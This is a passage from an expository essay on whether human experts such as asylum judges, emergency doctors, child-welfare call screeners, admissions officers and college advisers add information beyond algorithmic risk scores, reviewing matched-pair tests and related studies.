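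Cultural differences can make such signs even less reliable. Levine (2018) notes that people everywhere believe liars avoid eye contact, but customs about looking officials in the eye vary. Suppose that among people from the judge's own country, 30% of liars and 20% of honest witnesses look down while they answer. Looking down would be a weak sign of lying. Suppose also that an applicant comes from a country where 70% of people look down when they speak to a judge, whether or not they are lying. His lowered eyes would not help the judge tell whether he was lying. If she relied on what she had learned at home, she would become suspicious of 70% of the honest applicants from that country.

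It is also harder to judge whether a witness is truthful when they speak through an interpreter. The judge hears the interpreter's tone and choice of words, and a long pause may only mean that a phrase was hard to translate.

The effects of trauma could mislead a judge in a similar way. A woman who describes being tortured may look away, stop mid-sentence or speak without emotion. The first two fit the popular image of a liar, and the third may seem wrong to a judge who expects tears. A judge could correct for this if she knew how often honest survivors behave this way, but asylum judges seldom find out which applicants were honest.

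Leggatt's advice to focus on the content of the testimony would avoid many of these errors, but not all. Trauma can also affect memory, so an honest applicant may give different dates in two interviews. However, lawyers and appeal judges can see an inconsistency in the transcript and ask for an explanation or a medical report. They can't do the same with a judge's feeling that the applicant looked dishonest, particularly if the judge never wrote it down.

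## Emergency doctors and child-protection screeners, whose extra information can help

Most of the bail judges would have made better decisions by keeping to their own habits, though a minority may have used private information well. Emergency doctors have a better chance of learning something useful, because they can examine patients and ask them questions. For example, blood thinners make severe bleeding more likely, but a common risk score for patients with bleeding in the gut doesn't include them. The medical record may not mention them either if the patient has rarely seen a doctor, but the emergency doctor can ask. The answer is a fact about the patient's treatment, so it is more like Meehl's broken leg than a defendant's nervous manner.

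### Swapping decisions between matching patients

Alur and colleagues studied 3,617 patients who came to three American hospitals with acute bleeding in the digestive tract between 2014 and 2018. An emergency doctor had to decide whether to admit each patient or send them home. The Glasgow-Blatchford score helps doctors decide by adding up points for two blood tests, blood pressure, pulse, fainting, black stools, heart failure and liver disease. One of the blood tests is scored differently for men and women. Totals range from 0 to 23, and guidelines suggest that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

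The researchers counted an outcome as serious if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to come back to the hospital within 30 days. They treated each admission as a prediction of a serious outcome. Their test for private information works like this:

1. Pair patients who match on all nine facts behind the score.
2. Count the mistakes in the doctors' decisions about these patients. A mistake means admitting someone who had no serious outcome, or sending home someone who did.
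3. Toss a coin for each pair. If it lands heads, swap the two decisions, so that each patient gets the decision the doctor made about the other. Then count the mistakes again.
4. Repeat step 3 a thousand times and see how often the shuffled decisions contain fewer mistakes than the real ones. Settle ties by a coin toss.

If doctors knew nothing relevant beyond the nine facts, each decision would suit either patient in the pair equally well, so swapping the two decisions would remove mistakes about as often as it added them.

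Here is an invented example with six pairs:

| Pair | First patient | Second patient | Real mistakes | Mistakes after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Admitted, serious outcome | Sent home, fine | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | Admitted, serious outcome | Sent home, fine | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | Admitted, serious outcome | Sent home, fine | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | Admitted, fine | Sent home, serious outcome | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | Admitted, serious outcome | Admitted, fine | 1 | 1 |
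| 6 | Admitted, fine | Sent home, fine | 1 | 1 |

The doctors made four mistakes. Swapping changes nothing in the last two pairs, because either the decisions or the outcomes were the same for both patients. The other four pairs can be swapped or left alone in 16 equally likely ways. One of the 16 produces only two mistakes, four produce four mistakes, and the other 11 produce more. If half the ties are counted as better than the doctors' record, random swapping does better 3 times in 16, or 19% of the time. That is weak evidence that the doctors knew anything extra. If there had been eight pairs like the first three and none like the fourth, only one arrangement in 256 would have matched the doctors' record.

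The real results were much clearer:

| Pairs used | Swaps that would add mistakes | Swaps that would remove mistakes | How often chance did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 6% |
| 250 | 12 | 1 | 0.3% |
| 500 | 21 | 2 | Less than 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 42 | 2 | Less than 0.1% |
| 1,808 | 66 | 4 | Less than 0.1% |

In the 1,000 closest pairs, swapping the doctors' decisions would have changed the number of mistakes in only 44. In 42 of those, the doctors had admitted the patient who had a serious outcome and sent home the one who didn't. No formula that uses only the nine facts could have distinguished the two patients, because they were identical on those facts.

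### How much the matches prove

The test depends on close matches. If one patient in a pair has much lower blood pressure than the other, a doctor who admits that patient may be responding to the recorded blood pressure. The test would then wrongly indicate that the doctor has private information. The first 1,000 pairs matched exactly, but 265 of the full 1,808 did not. Exact matches become rarer as the list of recorded facts grows, so the method works best with short lists.

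Even patients who match exactly are matched only on what goes into the score. The score sorts blood test results into bands, so two patients can match even if one has a worse result, and it leaves out age. A doctor could therefore pass the test by reading the chart carefully, without noticing anything about the patient in person. Alur and colleagues report similar results with other definitions of the recorded facts, but the test is still better evidence that doctors use information missing from the score than that they use information nobody has written down. It also can't separate the effect of a patient's answers from that of the doctor's general impression of how ill the patient looks.

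Missing outcomes are less of a problem here than in bail cases, because researchers can still see whether a patient who goes home dies or comes back to the hospital. The emergency doctors also didn't determine the outcomes directly, because a specialist usually decided whether an admitted patient needed urgent treatment.

However, only patients in the hospital can get that treatment. If two patients are equally sick, the one in the hospital might have a procedure as a precaution, which counts as a serious outcome, while the other stops bleeding at home and counts as fine. The doctor would seem to have told them apart. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't account for decisions that change outcomes. But admission by itself would have to multiply the odds of a serious outcome by about 21, the ratio of 42 to 2, to explain the whole result. Return visits also partly offset this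 bias, since they count only for patients who were first sent home. So the doctors probably had useful information, even if the test exaggerates how much.

### Better informed but less accurate

The same doctors look unimpressive in a direct comparison with the score:

| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Share of serious cases admitted | Share of other cases sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
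| Doctors' choices | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score of 1 or more | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Score of 2 or more | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score of 3 or more | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score of 8 or more | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The doctors made the right decision 55% of the time, while admitting only patients with a score of at least 8 would have been right 79% of the time. But that rule would have sent home more than a quarter of the patients who had serious outcomes. Accuracy alone isn't enough to decide whether to replace the doctors, because it gives the same weight to an unnecessary night in the hospital and a missed emergency, which doctors plainly consider worse.

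Most of the doctors' disadvantage comes from caution. The rule that admits anyone with at least one point admits nearly the same share of patients as the doctors and performs about as well. Of every 1,000 patients, the guideline rule, which requires at least two points, would admit about 60 fewer than the doctors did and send home roughly four more with serious outcomes. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many unnecessary admissions are worth accepting to catch one more serious outcome.

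Since the doctors have information the score doesn't include, combining the two could be better than choosing between them. To combine them, a hospital has to know which patients the doctor's opinion helps with. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) tried sorting 2,893 of the patients into groups whose members had identical score inputs. They got 669 groups, most with only a handful of patients, so they couldn't reliably tell which patients the doctors' opinions helped with.

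The researchers had more success with larger groups. Among patients with the same total score, the doctors' decisions still predicted outcomes at most score levels, including those just above and just below 2. This is weaker evidence of private information than the matched pairs, because patients can reach the same total in different ways, and a doctor might weigh the nine facts better than the score does. They then used simple decision trees to reduce more than 5,000 possible combinations of facts to seven groups. For each group, a hospital could choose whether to follow the score or ask the doctor.

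### Cases that models can't tell apart

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, give a general version of this method. They start with a set of models that someone might realistically use and look for groups of cases within which none of those models predicts the outcome much better than chance. The records within a group can differ, as long as the differences don't help any of the models predict the outcome.

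Within each group, the researchers fit a straight line that predicts the outcome, y, from the person's judgment, h. The line's slope is Cov(y, h) / Var(h). Compared with giving every case the group's average risk, using the line reduces the mean squared error by Cov(y, h)² / Var(h). A judgment between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above one quarter, so the reduction is at least 4Cov(y, h)². This leads to a guarantee for each group:

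error using the line ≤ error of any model in the set − 4Cov(y, h)² + 2α

Here α is the largest covariance between any model's predictions and the outcome within the group. If the models predict almost nothing within the group, α is close to zero, and any information about the outcome in the person's judgment improves the prediction. If the judgment contains no such information, the slope is zero and the judgment doesn't affect the prediction.

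Fitting a line can recover useful information from someone who overreacts, like the judge in the earlier example who estimated a 40% risk for nervous defendants and 0% for calm ones. The line would turn her estimates into the true risks, 25% and 15%. But fitting it requires outcomes for everyone in the group, which bail courts don't have.

The researchers tried the idea on 500 chest X-rays, using eight models from the leaderboard of a public competition. The task was to spot atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of a lung. The majority verdict of five radiologists served as the correct answer, and three other radiologists were compared with the models. Overall, the radiologists and the models did about equally well.

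The radiologists seemed more useful on 148 X-rays, nearly 30% of the total, for which all eight models predicted a collapse. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Reader | Collapses found, out of 106 | Clear X-rays recognized, out of 42 | Correct, out of 148 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the eight models | 106 | 0 | 106 |
| First radiologist | 89 | 18 | 107 |
| Second radiologist | 77 | 20 | 97 |
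| Third radiologist | 99 | 8 | 107 |

Alur and colleagues say the radiologists outperformed every model in this group, based on the correlation between the readings and the correct answers. A model that always gives the same answer has no such correlation. But replacing the models' answers with a radiologist's would have gained one correct diagnosis in two cases and lost nine in the other.

The radiologists' opinions were still informative. There was a collapse 79% of the time when the first radiologist saw one, and 49% of the time when the first radiologist saw none. Asking the radiologist would help a doctor who would start treatment at 79% but order another scan at 49%, but would add almost nothing for a doctor who had to give a yes-or-no diagnosis.

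These radiologists saw only the X-ray, so they had no facts that the models lacked. They must have read the same picture differently. Their advantage may also not be entirely real, because other radiologists decided what counted as correct, and people with the same training may share habits unrelated to the patient's lungs. The pattern was similar for two other conditions, but the data on another two were too limited to tell.

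The paper also contains a rare test of impressions. People looked at photographs of groups who had just tried to solve an escape room, a game in which players solve puzzles to get out of a room, and guessed whether each group had succeeded. A model based on 33 features of the photographs, such as the number of people and their mix of ages, was right 72.2% of the time. The most accurate set of human participants was right 67.3% of the time, but their guesses helped to predict success among groups to which the model gave similar chances. Perhaps they noticed who looked pleased. That would be a real signal in people's appearance, but one much easier to read than the signal a judge needs, because the players already knew how the game had ended.

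### A fault in a child-protection score

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, receives about 15,000 calls a year about possible child abuse or neglect, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). Call workers decide which ones to investigate. They know what the caller said, and they can look up the family's history with child welfare, the courts and other public services. In August 2016, the county began giving them a score from 1 to 20 that condenses those records into a prediction. If the part of the score that predicts whether the child will be placed outside the home reaches 18, a worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

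The county later discovered that some database searches had wrongly returned zeros, so workers had seen scores based on incomplete histories. Most of the errors were small, but some were large. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the workers' decisions. They left out calls that the law required the county to investigate and calls about families already under investigation. Their data cover 11,802 referrals from January 2015 to December 2017.

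| Calls, by the score workers saw | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All calls with a supervisor flag | 66% |
| Calls with a supervisor flag caused by the fault | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15, which should have been higher | Almost 60% |
| Other calls with a score of 11 to 15 | About 30% |

The workers did take the scores into account. After the county introduced them, the share of calls it investigated stayed at about 45%, but workers chose more high-scoring calls for investigation and fewer low-scoring ones. They departed from the scores more often when the scores were wrong, particularly when the scores were too low. When scores were too high, workers clearly corrected for it only at the top of the scale.

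Investigators' findings are consistent with this. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case more than half the time if the score should have been higher, compared with 15% of the time otherwise. But nobody learned what investigators would have found in the calls that screeners turned away. The decision to open a case is also a judgment, made by someone who may have seen the same family history as the screener.

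De-Arteaga and colleagues studied past decisions. The scoring errors weren't assigned at random, so families with faulty scores may have differed from other families in ways that affected the decisions. It also isn't clear why workers began investigating more of the calls that should have had a supervisor flag. The investigation rate for all such calls rose from 58% to 71% after the county introduced the score, but the rate was about the same whether the displayed score was high or much too low. If workers could recognize these calls without a correct score, the score's introduction doesn't readily explain the increase.

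A bigger limit is that the workers could still open the correct records. When a score was calculated as if a family had no history, they could see its actual history. This is a strong argument for letting people overrule a score, because software will have faults and a worker who can check the original facts may catch them. But it doesn't show that the workers had useful information beyond what a correct score would capture. To test that, researchers would have to compare families with the same correct score and check whether the workers' decisions still predicted what happened to the children. Even if they did, the workers' advantage could come from the caller's account of a particular incident rather than from an impression of the parents, whom the workers haven't met.

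Workers may also improve decisions in ways largely unrelated to accuracy. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a study in which Cheng and colleagues found that the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children in Allegheny County was 9% under the workers' decisions and would have been 20% if the county had followed the algorithm alone. A smaller gap may be fairer, but it isn't evidence that workers predicted harm better.

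### College admissions officers and two competing scores

In Allegheny County, workers had to notice that a score was wrong. Lee and colleagues studied a case in which two scores disagreed and neither was known to be better. They worked with a selective American university that received 19,545 applications in the 2022 regular admissions round. They built two models that rated each applicant from 1 to 10. The models were trained on slightly different past years and had similar accuracy, but they gave different ratings to 73% of applicants. Admissions officers saw one of the two ratings for each application, chosen at random.

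Where the ratings differed, showing the higher one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33. Lee and colleagues conclude that the choice of model made little difference. That is a reasonable reading, but the data are consistent with both no effect and an increase of about 1 percentage point. Because the university admitted only about 4% of these applicants, an increase of that size would raise an applicant's chances by roughly a quarter.

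The officers read recommendation letters and reports from school counselors, which the models didn't have. But the study can't show whether they used this information well. The models used the university's past decisions to predict whether it would admit someone, and the study didn't measure how the students did afterwards. If a rating didn't change an officer's decision, the officer could have been relying on a thoughtful letter or on a whim.

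### What college advisers learn by asking

*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) reports later outcomes for students at Georgia State University, where advisers worked with software that flagged struggling students. In a randomized trial, students who got more intensive advising from them had grade averages 0.16 points higher after four years than students with ordinary advisers. The trial doesn't show how much of this difference came from the advisers' judgment, because the program also included regular reviews of each student's degree plan and gave each adviser only about 150 students.

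To look for private information, the researchers adapted the matched-pairs test by swapping actions, such as telling a student to change their schedule, rather than predictions, between students with similar recorded data. They checked whether the real actions were more closely related to that semester's grades, or to enrollment in the next one, than the swapped actions were. They tested for both positive and negative links because good advice might raise grades, but advisers might also give it mainly to students in trouble, who could still end up with lower grades than their classmates.

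Five of the 20 kinds of action passed. Helping a student develop a degree plan was associated with higher grades, and recommending a schedule was associated with staying enrolled. Correcting a schedule, warning about progress towards a degree and asking a student to make an appointment were all associated with lower grades. These five kinds made up 5,615 of the 8,385 actions in the data, which is the basis for the study's estimate that two-thirds of the advisers' actions were plausibly expert.

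That figure is best read as an upper limit on what this test detected, because it counts every action of a kind that passed, including routine ones. Schechtman and colleagues define an expert action as one that helps the student, that the adviser chose because of a fact the algorithm didn't have, and that helps more because of that fact. They prove that no amount of data on records, actions and outcomes can establish that an action meets all three conditions. For example, a student who already plans to return next semester is more likely to ask for help with a schedule, so schedule advice would be correlated with staying enrolled even if it was useless.

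The matches are also much looser than in the bleeding study. The researchers paired students on the current semester and on facts from when they first enrolled, such as high school grades, but not on earlier college grades. An adviser who saw that a student had failed two courses last term and warned the student about their progress could pass the test using a fact that any university database contains.

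The advisers' own notes show more of what they knew. When they asked a student to make an appointment, the most common reason was that the student had missed one or hadn't booked one. This made up 109 of the 166 reasons the researchers counted for that action, and a computer could easily track it. Other notes contain facts that would be harder to collect in advance. One student had nowhere permanent to live. Another was in college mainly because of pressure from a parent, so the adviser looked for classes that might inspire the student.

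A third student had a health condition that made it hard to walk far, so the adviser arranged classes in buildings close together. The adviser could see what would help from the condition alone, without judging the student's character or estimating their chance of dropping out.
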